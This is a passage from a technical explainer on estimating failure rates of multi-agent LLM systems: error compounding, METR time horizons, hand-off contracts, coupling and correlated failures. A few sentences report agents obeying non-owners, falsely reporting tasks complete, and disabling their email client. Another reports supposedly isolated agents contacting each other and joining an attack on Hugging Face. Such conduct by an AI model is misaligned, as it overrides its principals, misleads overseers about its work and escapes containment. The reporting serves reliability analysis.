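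That plateau depends on every error being reversible, and some errors, such as a refund sent to a stranger, may not be. Suppose each unrepaired error also has a 2% chance per step of doing permanent damage. About one error in six, 2 / (2 + 10), then becomes permanent before the agent repairs it. Success is about 80% after 100 steps and 20% after 1,000, so it again falls towards zero, though much more slowly than without repair.

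Evidence on how often agents repair their errors is limited. Sinha and colleagues told models to recheck the running total on every turn. This helped Gemma 3 models at first, but the extra text used up their context window (the amount of text a model can take in at once), and their accuracy later collapsed. Qwen3 reasoning models gained almost nothing and sometimes made arithmetic errors in the recheck.

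Wang and colleagues report that 72% of the failed runs contained evidence against the error before the failure, and that in 88% of those runs no agent acted on it. No response removed the fault in any run. However, they studied only failed runs and traced the fault responsible for each failure, so their data could hardly include a successful repair. Estimates of d, r and g have to come from all runs, including the successful ones. Their records are more useful for choosing a repair. Returning the agent to its state just before the fault would have been enough in 35 of the 95 runs, but in 56 the fault lay in a plan or policy that the agent would have followed again.

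Restarting the whole run is another option. Lee estimates that restarting the third of runs furthest from the canonical path, three-quarters of the way through, would raise their success rate from 44.9% to 53.7%. He hasn't tested this, and the estimate assumes that a restarted run would follow the path as closely as successful runs do.

### Which steps count

Language models write long documents that hold together, contrary to a well-known argument that applies pⁿ to single tokens, the words or pieces of words that a model produces one at a time. By this argument, if each token has a 1% chance of being wrong, 100 tokens will all be correct only 37% of the time, and a long document has almost no chance of being right. The computer scientist Yann LeCun has used the argument to claim that such models are doomed.

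Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Exponential Decay*, reply that only a few tokens matter. Most are easy to predict from their surroundings, and a slip in one of them does little harm. The key tokens are the ones that depend on distant context or carry a fact or a logical turn. With k key tokens among n, they propose:

P(correct) ≈ (1 − e_key)ᵏ × (1 − e_non)ⁿ⁻ᵏ

where e_key and e_non are the error rates for key tokens and for the rest. If e_non is close to zero, success depends on how k grows with n. Suppose k grows in proportion to the logarithm of n, so that k = c × ln(n). Then (1 − e_key)ᵏ equals n raised to the fixed negative power c × ln(1 − e_key), which falls much more slowly than an exponential. If k grows like the square root of n, the decline lies between the two. And if k stops growing because the task needs only so many decisions, success stops falling.

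The argument refutes the claim that every token carries the same risk, but it doesn't show that exponential decay goes away. Arbuzov and colleagues rely on a measurement that about 9% of tokens are key, and they expect this share to be stable. But if the share is stable, the number of key tokens, k, grows in proportion to the text length, n, so the decline is still exponential, only slower. With 1% errors on key tokens and none elsewhere, 1,000 tokens are all correct 40% of the time and 10,000 tokens 0.01% of the time. They hypothesize that k grows more slowly than n, but acknowledge that nobody has yet measured k and the two error rates together on one benchmark. The error rate of the other tokens must also fall fast enough as texts get longer. If it stayed at 1 in 100,000, then 100,000 of these tokens would all be correct only 37% of the time.

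When estimating a chain's reliability, it helps to count the decisions that can make the result unacceptable, rather than tokens. Stage A might write sixty tokens for each refund, but it fills in only four fields, and different wording in the "reason" field does no harm if stage B applies the same policy.

### Success against the length of a task

The most influential use of an exponential curve for AI agents doesn't count steps at all. METR, a research organisation, gives agents software and research tasks and records how long people take to do the same tasks. An agent's 50% time horizon is the task length, in human working time, at which it succeeds half the time. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, suggested that an agent has a constant chance of failing in each minute of that human time. Its success rate on a task of length t would then be

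S(t) = 2^(−t / T₅₀)

where T₅₀ is the 50% horizon. Like a radioactive atom, the agent has a half-life. Doubling the length of a task squares the success rate, and the 80% horizon is ln(0.8) / ln(0.5) = 0.32 times the 50% horizon. METR's figures for Claude 3.7 Sonnet were 15 and 59 minutes, a ratio of 0.25, which Ord considered close enough given the noise. He took the fit as indirect evidence that long tasks consist of many subtasks, all of which must succeed, and that agents are poor at recovering from mistakes.

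Later analysis found evidence against a constant failure rate. Hamilton (2026) fitted METR's data with a Weibull curve, S(t) = exp(−(t/λ)^κ), which adds a shape parameter κ. When κ is 1, the curve is the same as Ord's model. When κ is below 1, the risk per minute falls as task length increases. The fitted κ was below 1 for every AI model, 0.6 to 0.9 for the best models, and about 0.37 for people. Ord accepted in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026) that the rate probably isn't constant.

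The data don't fully support that title. METR's curve compares tasks of different lengths and doesn't follow the early and late parts of one run. Ord noted in a 2025 footnote that a mixture of easier and harder tasks bends the curve in the same way even if the risk is constant within each task. The half-easy, half-hard tasks described earlier have this effect. So a κ below 1 is evidence against one constant failure rate for the whole set of tasks, but it doesn't show that agents become less likely to fail as a run continues.

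Newer figures are further from Ord's original ratio. In March 2026, METR (2026) examined how its estimates depend on the choice of curve and on errors in the recorded task lengths. Correcting for those errors put the horizons of Claude Opus 4.6, then the top model on this measure, at 1 hour 16 minutes for 80% success and 7 hours 38 minutes for 50%. The ratio is 0.17, about half the ratio a constant rate would give. Two other curves give 0.18 and 0.19. The correction is rough, and METR warns against reading too much into it.

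The difference is small near the middle of the curve and large at high reliability. If an agent has a 50% horizon of ten hours, its 99% horizon is about nine minutes with a constant failure rate, but about half a minute with a Weibull κ of 0.6. METR's own logistic curve predicts tasks left out of the fit about as well as the Weibull does, yet by Ord's estimate its 99% horizon is twenty times longer. METR (2026) said in January that fitting a 99% horizon would require about 300 highly varied tasks in each range of lengths and far fewer flawed tasks. An analyst who needs 99% reliability should therefore test at that level on tasks of the relevant length rather than extrapolate from a 50% horizon.

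None of these curves gives a failure rate per step. An hour of human work might take an agent ten steps or two hundred. A long task may also fail because it needs a skill the agent lacks, in which case every run fails at the same place.

### Signs that the chain model is wrong

If every step has the same success rate, the logarithm of the overall success rate falls in a straight line as steps are added, starting from 100% success at zero steps. As a quick check, doubling the number of steps should square the overall success rate. In Mittal's tool-use task, an agent had to follow a hidden chain of links. Qwen2.5-72B succeeded in 87% of runs with eight links, so a constant rate per step predicts 76% with sixteen, but it succeeded in only 13%. All the success rates for this task are close to multiples of one fifteenth, which suggests about 15 runs for each, but chance alone is very unlikely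 to explain a gap that large.

*Beyond pass@1* found the opposite pattern, with success levelling off on longer tasks. Average success was 76.3% on short tasks, 59.8% on medium ones, 50.5% on long ones and 52.1% on very long ones. A fixed failure rate per step can't produce this levelling off, regardless of the change between short and medium tasks. The figures average ten models of different ability, which also flattens the curve because the strongest models account for a growing share of successes as tasks get longer.

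| Success as steps are added | Possible causes | What to check |
|---|---|---|
| Levels off | Easy and hard tasks mixed together; repair; few decisive steps | Repeat runs on the same task; count repairs |
| Falls faster and faster | Later steps are harder; long histories reduce accuracy | Test late steps with a correct history |
| Is already below 100% on the shortest tasks | A one-off failure, such as a broken login; faulty tests | Read the failures on one-step tasks |
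| Falls in a straight line on a log scale | Constant rate, or opposite effects that cancel | Measure the conditional rate at several steps |

A straight line doesn't prove that the rate is constant. Mittal compared pⁿ only with a straight-line decline and a sudden threshold, so pⁿ would probably have fit better than the alternatives even if the curve had been gently bent.

A more direct test is to estimate the risk at each step separately. *Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents* (2026) does this with logistic regression. Its model for the chance h(t) that an event happens at step t, if it hasn't happened before, is logit(h(t)) = αₜ + other terms, with a separate αₜ for each step. The event there is an agent making a claim that ends the run, but an analyst can use the first error instead. If the αₜ are all about equal, it is reasonable to assume a constant rate. The other terms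 should include task difficulty, or a mixture of easy and hard tasks will again make the risk appear to fall.

The refund chain has only three stages, each with a different job, so there is no curve to plot. The company can instead check each factor of the chain rule on live requests. If stage B fails 7% of the time in service, as in the earlier example, the product becomes 0.96 × 0.93 × 0.98 and the chain's failure rate is 12.5%. The chain rule still applies, with the 7% replacing the 3% from the isolated test.

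## Coupled components: failures that appear only in combination

Suppose the refund company runs its three stages together on real requests, without the reviewer, and 14% of the payment orders contain a wrong field. The isolated failure rates of 4%, 3% and 2% add up to only 9%. If those rates covered every failure that occurs when the stages run together, the overall rate couldn't exceed 9%, so the isolated tests must have missed something. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2025) warn organisations in *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* that "a collection of safe agents does not guarantee a safe collection of agents". The extra failures often come from coupling, which means that one component's behaviour changes another's inputs, state or failure rate.

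### How components affect one another

The best-known mechanism is an error that passes down the chain. Stage A misreads an amount but returns a well-formed record, so stage B accepts it. Such errors can't explain the gap by themselves, because the 9% is already based on the assumption that every stage error ruins the order. They add failures beyond the 9% only if the upstream test counted the faulty output as acceptable. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes such a case, in which agents worked in sequence to estimate a probability. The later stages produced a confident estimate without checking whether the evidence they received had any substance. A test of the first stage that checked only the format of its evidence would have found no fault.

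A component may also receive inputs unlike those it was tested on. *Compound AI System Reliability* (Paul and Nandy, 2026) describes a system in which a retriever finds documents and a generator answers questions from them. Rebuilding the document index changed the scale of the numbers that the retriever used to compare texts. The retriever began to send irrelevant documents, and the generator wrote confident wrong answers from them. The system's F1 score, which combines the share of its answers that are right with the share of right answers it finds, fell from 0.82 to 0.59. Nobody noticed for 11 days, during which every check on the individual components passed.

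However, those checks tracked delays and error messages, so they couldn't have detected a wrong answer from any component. Paul and Nandy conclude from 150 incidents that such systems fail at the boundaries between components and not within them. That conclusion is too strong, since two of their five categories, retrieval failures and generation failures, are failures within components.

Components can also have conflicting assumptions, as in the earlier example where stage B read day-first dates as month-first. Their permissions can conflict too. The company might allow stage A to copy a customer's card number into the record but forbid stage B to handle card numbers. Each stage follows its own rules when run alone, so the conflict appears only when stage A passes the record to stage B.

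Shared memory lets one error affect many requests. If stage A saves a note that a customer pays in dollars when she pays in pounds, all her later refunds may be wrong. A test that starts each request with an empty memory can't reveal this. In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) gave six agents much more freedom, with long-term memory, email accounts, a chat server and a command line, and asked twenty researchers to try to break them over two weeks. The agents could rewrite their own operating instructions, which the software fed to the model on every turn.

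The study's eleven cases include agents obeying people who weren't their owners, unsafe practices spreading between agents, and agents reporting a task as complete when it wasn't. One agent had no tool for deleting emails, so it disabled its whole email client to protect a secret, without properly checking that the secret was gone. A single case is enough to show that a failure can happen. But the researchers were looking for failures and the study gives no rates, so an analyst can use it to add events to a fault tree but not to assign them probabilities. Humans also started most of the agents' actions, so the study is weak evidence of how often agents would mislead one another on their own.

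In a feedback loop, a system's outputs change its later inputs. Suppose the company adjusts stage B's policy prompt using past refunds that drew no complaint. Customers rarely complain about being paid too much, so the examples increasingly favour overpayment. A one-day test would probably miss a loop that takes months to have an effect. *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026) cites earlier work on such loops, and on accidents caused by interactions between controllers even though every component worked as designed.

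Finally, agents that discuss a question can talk each other out of the right answer. In another case from *Coordination as an Architectural Layer*, peer criticism suppressed a correct minority view. The risk grows when several agents repeat the same false belief. If each colleague who holds the belief passes it on with probability a, independently of the others, an agent with k such colleagues adopts it with probability 1 − (1 − a)ᵏ. If a is 30%, the agent has a 30% chance of adopting the belief with one such colleague and a 66% chance with three.

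*From Spark to Fire* (2026) models adoption with a product of this kind. The researchers planted an error in the first agent's instructions and tracked the share of agents that adopted it. In chains, the error spread one agent at a time. Because they planted the error, the results show how errors spread but not how often they arise.

### Conditions for a safe hand-off

An analyst can look for some of these problems before running anything. Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj (2026), in *Agent Behavioral Contracts II*, give each agent a contract. It states what must be true before the agent starts, what the agent must keep true, which actions it may take and how it recovers from a violation. The hand-off has a requirement of its own, the hand-off invariant. Agent A can pass work to agent B if four conditions hold:

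- **Matching interface.** Every type of output that A can produce is a type that B accepts. A date field passes to a date field.
- **Discharged assumptions.** What A guarantees, together with the hand-off invariant, implies everything that B assumes. The day-first date fails here even though it passes the first condition. An invariant that fixes the order of day and month would repair it.
- **Consistent permissions.** The contracts allow A nothing that they prohibit to B. The card number fails here.
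- **Safe recovery.** After A recovers from a violation, the result still meets B's preconditions. If stage A reads a message again because the order number was invalid, the second record must be as complete as the first.

These conditions are enough if both agents always keep their contracts. Real agents sometimes don't, and the hand-off can fail too. Let p_A and p_B be the probabilities that A and B satisfy their contracts, and p_h the probability that the hand-off invariant holds. The reliability of the pair is then at least

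p_A × p_h × p_B

For a chain of n agents, Bhardwaj and colleagues multiply the reliabilities of the n agents and the n − 1 hand-offs between them. In the refund system, if each of the two hand-offs succeeded on 97% of requests, the failure rate would rise from 8.74% to 1 − 0.96 × 0.97 × 0.97 × 0.97 × 0.98 = 14.1%. Hand-off failures, which are easy to overlook, would therefore be enough to explain the measured result.

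The formula needs a fifth condition. Writing E_A, E_h and E_B for the three events, it is P(E_B | E_A and E_h) = P(E_B | E_h). In words, once the hand-off is sound, whether A kept its contract has no further bearing on B's chances. Without that condition, the chain rule still gives an exact answer:

P(E_A) × P(E_h | E_A) × P(E_B | E_A and E_h)

The analyst should measure the hand-off on requests that A handled correctly, and B on requests where both A and the hand-off succeeded. A shared model can break the fifth condition even if neither agent influences the other. A channel missing from the diagram can also break it. In August 2026, METR reported that agents supposedly isolated during an OpenAI evaluation in July had been in contact, and that hundreds of them had joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

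### Measuring the excess

The contract conditions cover only the hand-offs that someone thought to describe. To find out whether testing the components in isolation missed any failures, the company needs to run the whole system. It should draw the requests for the system test and the component tests at random from the same pool, and use one definition of failure throughout. If the component tests used easier requests, some of the extra failures in the system test would come from its harder mix of requests instead of from coupling.

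Let q be the system's measured failure rate and s the sum of the isolated rates. Three other quantities connect them:

- o is the amount by which s double-counts requests with more than one stage error
- m is the rate at which a stage makes an error but the final order is still correct
- z is the rate of system failures that the isolated figures don't cover

The share of requests with at least one known stage error is s − o. Subtracting the harmless ones and adding the uncovered failures gives

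q = s − o − m + z, and therefore z = (q − s) + o + m

Neither o nor m can be negative, so z is at least q − s, which is 14% − 9% = 5 percentage points. If the stage errors are independent and none is harmless, o is 0.26 points and z is 5.26. If stage A also misreads every request that B or C gets wrong, still with no harmless errors, o is 5 points and z is 10.

The 5 points are an estimate from samples. Suppose the company saw 70 failures in 500 runs of the whole system and tested each stage on a separate sample of 1,000. The standard error of a rate p measured on n requests is √(p(1 − p)/n). For the excess, the squares of the four standard errors add up:

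√(0.14 × 0.86/500 + 0.04 × 0.96/1000 + 0.03 × 0.97/1000 + 0.02 × 0.98/1000) = 0.018

The 95% interval extends about 1.96 standard errors either side of the estimate, giving an excess of 1.5 to 8.5 points. The company can be fairly confident that the isolated figures understate the failure rate, but not that they do so by exactly 5 points. With 14 failures in only 100 system runs, the interval would run from −2 to 12 points, so there might be no excess.

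This approximation is poor when failures are rare. For end-to-end runs, Bhardwaj and colleagues use the Clopper–Pearson bound, which comes directly from the binomial distribution and is valid at any sample size. For 70 failures in 500 runs, the upper bound on the system's failure rate is 16.8% with 95% confidence.

Both methods assume that the requests are independent draws, and shared memory breaks that assumption. If one bad note causes 30 failures, those 30 carry little more information than one. With shared memory, the company should instead run many separate sequences of requests, each starting with a fresh memory, and calculate the interval from the variation between sequences. Comparing these sequences with runs that clear the memory after every request would also show how much of the excess comes from memory.

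### Finding where the excess arises

Reading the records of failed runs can help locate the excess, but judgments about what went wrong may be unreliable. *MAESTRO* (2026), a set of tests for multi-agent systems, reports that wrong runs often finish without any error message, and that language models judging the same failure under the same definitions can disagree about its cause.

An experiment is more reliable. Testers replace a stage's output with a known-correct one, run the rest of the system and measure how far the failure rate falls. They can either correct the wrong fields and keep the stage's own wording and layout, or replace the whole output with a clean one of the kind used in the isolated tests. The difference between the two results shows how much the hand-off adds to the failure rate.

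The refund company might get these results:

| What testers change | Failure rate |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 14.0% |
| Correct stage A's errors, keep its layout | 10.4% |
| Replace stage A's record with a clean one | 6.6% |
| Correct stage B's errors, keep its layout | 3.7% |
| Replace stage B's decision with a clean one | 2.0% |

Correcting stage A's errors reduces failures by 3.6 points, slightly less than its 4% failure rate, because some of those orders would have gone wrong later anyway. Tidying the layout of correct records reduces failures by another 3.8 points, so stage A's records are hard for stage B to use even when they contain no mistakes. The same comparison at the second hand-off gives 1.7 points. Together, the two hand-offs account for 5.5 points, which is consistent with an excess of at least 5.

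The results also give the hand-off terms for the formula. Stage B gets 93% of requests right when it receives correct records in stage A's layout, and 97% when it receives clean ones. If a failed hand-off always makes the receiving stage fail, the first hand-off holds on 0.93/0.97 = 95.9% of requests and the second on 0.963/0.98 = 98.3%. Putting these into the product gives a failure rate of 14.0% again. The analyst can either include the hand-off terms or raise stage B's failure rate to 7% and stage C's to 3.7%, but doing both would count the same failures twice.

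A difference of 3.8 points is only 19 requests out of 500, so sampling error matters here as well. It helps to use the same requests in every run and count how many change from failure to success. Models can also give different results on the same input, so testers should run the unaltered system twice to see how many results change by chance.

The experiment identifies the hand-off where the error arises, but not always a single component at fault. In the date example, changing either stage fixes the error, so the company can choose whichever change is cheaper, provided that no other component relies on the old format.

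### How common are interaction failures?

In *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (2025), Cemri, Pan and colleagues compiled the largest catalogue of multi-agent failures by studying seven popular frameworks for building such systems. They closely read about 150 records of runs and identified 14 kinds of failure. Annotators agreed well on the labels, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.88, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. A language model then labelled 1,642 runs. Of the failures it found, 44.2% were problems of system design, 32.3% were misalignment between agents and 23.5% were problems in checking the result.

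Cemri and colleagues didn't test the agents separately, so the 32.3% can't be read as the share of failures that component tests miss. Their categories also don't separate the failures such tests would catch from those they would miss. For example, repeating a step counts as a design problem, but an agent might also do it when tested alone. The percentages are shares of failures, not of requests, so they can't be used in a failure-rate formula. Better evidence that components aren't the only problem is that some systems improved when Cemri and colleagues redesigned them around the same model.

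The 14 kinds of failure are a useful checklist for systems whose agents share a workspace. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) finds some failures outside this list among agents that belong to different people and keep private information. Some of the 14, such as losing the shared conversation history, don't arise among such agents.

The most quoted numbers on the subject come from *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025), a study led by Google. It compared a single agent with four ways of organising several agents, using nine models and six benchmarks, 260 combinations in all, and gave each arrangement the same total token budget. In a blog post about an earlier version, Kim and Liu (2026, *Towards a science of scaling agent systems*) wrote that independent agents "amplified errors by 17.2x", while a central coordinator limited this to 4.4x.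 They described the measure as the rate at which one agent's mistake reaches the final result.

Independent agents could fail at most 1.9 times as often as the single agent here, because the single agent already failed on 53.4% of tasks on average. The 17.2 therefore can't mean that they fail 17 times as often. Just before quoting that figure, *Biological Motifs for Agentic Control* (2026) uses Boole's inequality to prove a related limit, that a system of n agents with separate subtasks and equal failure rates can fail at most n times as often as one agent. Kim and colleagues used no more than four agents in their main comparison.

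The later version of the study explains the figure. The 17.2 is a "trace-level" factor, estimated from the tokens in the records of runs, and is meant to measure the extra work that coordination failures cause. Kim and colleagues define a separate task-level ratio, the failure rate of the multi-agent system divided by that of the single agent, and put it at about 1.1 to 1.3. The average success rates in their paper give somewhat lower values:

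| Arrangement | Success rate | Failure rate relative to single agent | Trace-level factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 46.6% | 1.00 | 1.0 |
| Independent agents | 37.0% | 1.18 | 17.2 |
| Central coordinator | 46.3% | 1.01 | 4.4 |
| Agents that debate | 47.7% | 0.98 | 7.8 |
| Coordinator and debate | 45.2% | 1.03 | 5.1 |

Agents that debated failed slightly less often than a single agent, despite an "amplification" of 7.8. The factor is also hard to interpret for independent agents. They don't communicate, and Kim and colleagues recorded no coordination failures for them, so it is unclear what extra work the 17.2 measures. The factor also had no significant effect of its own on success once the study's statistical model included the other measures. For these reasons, 17.2 and 4.4 aren't suitable multipliers for any failure rate.

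Coordination failures, such as misread messages and conflicting assignments, can't occur with a single agent. Kim and colleagues found rates of 1.8% with a central coordinator, 3.2% with debate and 12.4% with both, so more elaborate communication created more of these failures. The effect of using several agents on success depended heavily on the task. With a central coordinator, success on financial analysis rose from 34.9% for a single agent to 63.1%, because agents could research different parts of a question in parallel. On a planning task set in Minecraft, success fell from 56.8% to 28.2%.

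Part of that fall may come from unnecessary work rather than errors at hand-offs. A single agent made one item in three turns, but the coordinated system assigned one agent to find the recipe, another to check the inventory and a third to make the item. The first two jobs were unnecessary and used up tokens from a fixed budget. Neither Cemri and colleagues nor Kim and colleagues measured how often each agent failed at its own part of the work, so we can't use either study to calculate any excess of the system's failure rate over the sum of its agents' rates.

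### When one component hides another's error

Coupling can also reduce failures. In the version of the refund system where stage B looks up the price in the order database, stage A can misread the amount without harming the customer. The term m in the equation for the excess covers such errors.

Kim and colleagues found something similar in systems where a coordinator or other agents checked the work. These systems made 22.7% fewer factual errors than a single agent on average, and 31.4% fewer in financial analysis. A single agent left out relevant context at rates of 15.8% to 25.2%, compared with 8.3% under a central coordinator. But across all six benchmarks, systems with a central coordinator failed at about as many tasks as a single agent. Evidently, either correcting factual errors saved few tasks or other problems cancelled out the benefit.

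Because of masking, a system that passes the excess test may still have interaction failures. If the refund company had measured 9%, equal to the sum, the lookup might have been correcting 3 points of stage A's errors while bad hand-offs added 3 points of new ones. To measure masking, testers can reverse the earlier experiment by planting errors in the records they give to stage B. If 200 records contain a wrong amount and 150 of the resulting orders are correct, the system repairs 75% of such errors. Real errors may be harder to repair than planted ones, especially if the same unclear message also causes the lookup to fail.

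The company still needs to track stage A's own failure rate, because the lookup can hide an increase. Suppose a model update raises stage A's rate of misread amounts from 1% to 5%. Customers would see almost no change until the database went down or someone removed the lookup to save time, and then one refund in twenty would be for the wrong amount.

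## Shared models and other common causes: measuring how often components fail together

The database lookup protects refund customers from stage A's mistakes only if it works on the requests that stage A gets wrong. Likewise, any backup helps only if it works when the component it backs up fails. As the example of the two filters showed, an analyst can't calculate how often components fail together from their separate failure rates alone. To find out, the analyst needs to list what the components share and then count how often they fail on the same request.

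### What components can share

| Shared item | How it could make two parts of the refund system fail together |
|---|---|
| Model weights | Stage A and the reviewer run on one model, which misreads "I sent back the second one" the same way both times |
| Base model | Two models started as the same model before further training, and both keep its weakness |
| Training data | Models from different companies learned the same mistake from the same web pages |
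| Prompt | Stage B and the reviewer both get a policy summary with an error in it |
| Retrieved evidence | Both components read the same wrong order record |
| Tools | Both use a currency converter that returns an old rate |
| Provider | One company's servers go down, and every component that runs on them stops |

An outage at a shared provider is the most obvious common cause. On 18 November 2025, a fault at Cloudflare, which carries traffic for many websites, left many people unable to use either ChatGPT or Claude for several hours. Different companies build those two products on different models, so a list of models alone wouldn't have shown that both depended on Cloudflare.

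An outage is easy to notice, and it doesn't count as a failure under the refund system's definition if no order goes out. But if the software sends orders unchecked whenever the reviewer doesn't respond, an outage that stops only the reviewer lets every faulty order through. An outage that also stops the stages avoids this harm, so sharing a provider can be safer in this respect, even though sharing a model makes the reviewer more likely to repeat a stage's mistake. The analyst therefore needs to ask what kind of failure each shared item would cause.

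### Why separately built components fail together

Components that share nothing listed in the table can still fail together, because some requests are hard for almost any component. Eckhardt and Lee (1985) built a probability model of this at NASA, in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*. They were studying N-version programming, in which several people or teams write the same program separately and the system compares the outputs.

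Let θ(x) be the probability that a program fails on input x, if someone picks the program at random from all those that programmers might have written. Eckhardt and Lee call this function the intensity of coincident errors. Now pick two programs independently. On input x, both fail with probability θ(x)². Averaging over all inputs gives

P(both fail) = E[θ²] = (E[θ])² + Var(θ)

E[θ] is the average program's failure rate, so the first term is the independence product. The second term, the variance of θ, is zero if every input is equally hard and positive otherwise. Programmers who never communicate will therefore still produce programs that fail together more often than the product predicts.

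Suppose 90% of refund messages are easy and stage A misreads 1% of them, while 10% are hard and it misreads 31%. Its overall failure rate is 0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 31% = 4%, as before. The company adds a second reader, built separately, with the same two rates. Both readers fail on

0.9 × 0.01² + 0.1 × 0.31² = 0.97% of messages

Multiplying the two readers' overall failure rates gives a joint failure rate of only 0.16%, about a sixth of the actual rate. When one reader fails, the other also fails 24% of the time, compared with 4% overall. Yet the readers share no parts, and their failures are independent within each group of messages.

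The joint failure rate is also more sensitive to the mix of messages than the separate rates are. If the share of hard messages doubles to 20%, each reader's failure rate rises from 4% to 7%, while the joint rate doubles to 1.9%.

The same formula applies to two runs of one language model if θ(x) is the chance that the model fails on request x. If repeated runs on the same request nearly always have the same outcome, θ is close to 0 or 1 on most requests. E[θ²] is then almost as large as the failure rate, so a second run is nearly useless as a backup. Language models come fairly close to this on some tasks. In Lee's data on tool use, 77.5% of model-task pairs had the same outcome in all three runs.

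Bev Littlewood and Douglas Miller extended the model in 1989 to cover components built by deliberately different methods. Each method has its own difficulty function, and the formula becomes

P(both fail) = E[θ_A] × E[θ_B] + Cov(θ_A, θ_B)

The covariance is positive if the same inputs tend to be hard for both methods. It is negative if the inputs that are hard for one tend to be easy for the other, and the two then fail together less often than they would if their failures were independent. Suppose the second reader is a set of fixed rules that also fails on 31% of its hard messages and 1% of the rest, but its hard 10% don't overlap with the language model's. Both readers then fail on 2 × 0.1 × 0.31 × 0.01 + 0.8 × 0.01² = 0.07% of messages, less than half the product of their failure rates. The company would have to test whether the hard messages overlap, because two designs that look very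 different may both struggle with a message that gives no order number.

Testing can also make components more alike. *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software* studies a trade-off in which debugging makes each version more reliable but may reduce the diversity between them. Suppose debugging the two original readers removes all their errors on easy messages but none on hard ones. Each reader's failure rate falls from 4% to 3.1%, but the rate at which both fail together falls only from 0.97% to 0.96%.

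### Twenty-seven programs for one task

Knight and Leveson describe the best-known test of independence in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986). Students at two American universities wrote 27 programs from one specification for a simple anti-missile system, which had to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor. Knight and Leveson told the students not to discuss the project with each other. To be included, each program had to pass its own set of 200 random test cases. The sets differed so that no common test would remove the faults that programs shared.

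They then ran all 27 programs on a million random cases and compared each program's 241 results per case with those of a reference program. Six never failed, 23 of the 27 were right on more than 99.9% of cases, and the worst was right on more than 99%. But on some cases, eight programs failed at once.

That would be very unlikely if the programs failed independently. Even if each of the 27 had failed on 1% of cases, which is worse than any of them did, the chance of eight failing together on at least one of a million cases would be roughly 1 in 5,000. Knight and Leveson's own statistical test, as quoted on Jack Ganssle's embedded software blog, rejected independence at the 99% confidence level.

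When Knight and Leveson asked the students in a questionnaire which parts of the problem had caused the most difficulty, the responses were "surprisingly similar", which suggests why their programs failed together. After a later analysis of the faults, Brilliant, Knight and Leveson (1990) concluded that minor differences in how people develop the software would do little to prevent correlated failures.

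Supporters of N-version programming disputed the experiment, and Knight and Leveson responded in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that some of them had misdescribed it. The experiment was narrow, with one problem and mostly inexperienced programmers. It shows that separate development doesn't guarantee independent failures, but using several versions can still help. Two programs can fail together far more often than the product of their individual failure rates predicts, yet still much less often than a single program fails.

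N-version programming has become topical again because language models write code cheaply. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) notes that people have started to generate many versions of a program from one specification. If one model writes all the versions, they are likely to have more faults in common than programs written by 27 different students.

### Counting joint failures

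To measure dependence, the analyst runs both components on the same requests, drawn from the operating mix, and scores each one separately against the correct result. Each request goes into one of four cells. Let n₁₁ be the number on which both fail, n₁₀ and n₀₁ the numbers on which only the first or only the second fails, and n₀₀ the number on which neither does. Several statistics summarise the table:

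- The joint failure rate is n₁₁ divided by the number of requests.
- The overlap is n₁₁ / (n₁₁ + n₁₀ + n₀₁). Of the requests that at least one component gets wrong, it is the share that both get wrong.
- Phi is the ordinary correlation between the two failures. If p₁ and p₂ are the separate failure rates and q is the joint rate, it equals (q − p₁p₂) / √(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)).
- The log odds ratio is ln(n₁₁n₀₀ / n₁₀n₀₁). It compares the odds that one component fails when the other has failed with the odds when the other has succeeded. Analysts often add ½ to each cell, so that an empty one doesn't cause a division by zero.

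Phi and the log odds ratio are both zero when failures are independent. The next table shows three of these statistics for the two earlier pairs of filters and for a new pair, in which filter 2 is much weaker and misses every message that filter 1 misses.

| | Independent misses | Clustered misses | Unequal filters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both miss | 10 | 60 | 100 |
| Only filter 1 misses | 90 | 40 | 0 |
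| Only filter 2 misses | 90 | 40 | 300 |
| Both catch the message | 810 | 860 | 600 |
| Overlap | 5% | 43% | 25% |
| Phi | 0 | 0.56 | 0.41 |
| Log odds ratio | 0.0 | 3.5 | 6.0 |

Filter 2 in the last column is useless as a backup because it catches nothing that filter 1 misses. Yet overlap and phi are both lower than for the clustered pair, because filter 2 also misses 300 messages that filter 1 catches, so the two sets of failures can't match exactly. With miss rates of 10% and 40%, overlap can't exceed 25% and phi can't exceed 0.41. The log odds ratio has no such limit, so it is highest for the unequal pair.

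The log odds ratio is better for comparing how strongly failures are associated when the failure rates differ. But it becomes unstable when a cell of the two-by-two table is nearly empty, and it doesn't give the failure rate of a redundant pair, which is the joint failure rate. For a larger pool, the corresponding figure is the all-fail rate, the share of requests on which every component is wrong.

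Joint failures may be too rare to count. If the components fail together on a fraction q of requests, a test of n requests will include at least one joint failure with probability 1 − (1 − q)ⁿ (Li, 2026, *Post-Hoc Trajectory-Risk Certification for Modular LLM-Based Security Agents*). To have a 95% chance of seeing one, the company needs about 3/q requests, which is roughly 300 if the two readers fail together on 0.97% of messages and 1,900 if they do so on 0.16%. Finding no joint failures in 200 messages is therefore poor evidence that the readers fail independently. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that when lives depend on software, the required failure rates are so low that no experiment can justify assuming independence.

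The way testers score components can also make them look more dependent than they are. Li's system first assigned network traffic to a broad category of attack, then identified the specific attack. In an early design, the second label was a fixed renaming of the first, so an error in one was almost always an error in the other. The correlation averaged 0.78, but it averaged 0.30 after Li replaced the second task with a separate one. A refund company would make a similar mistake if it compared stage B's decision with the customer's original message, because any misreading by stage A would then count as a failure of both stages.

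### Two copies of one model

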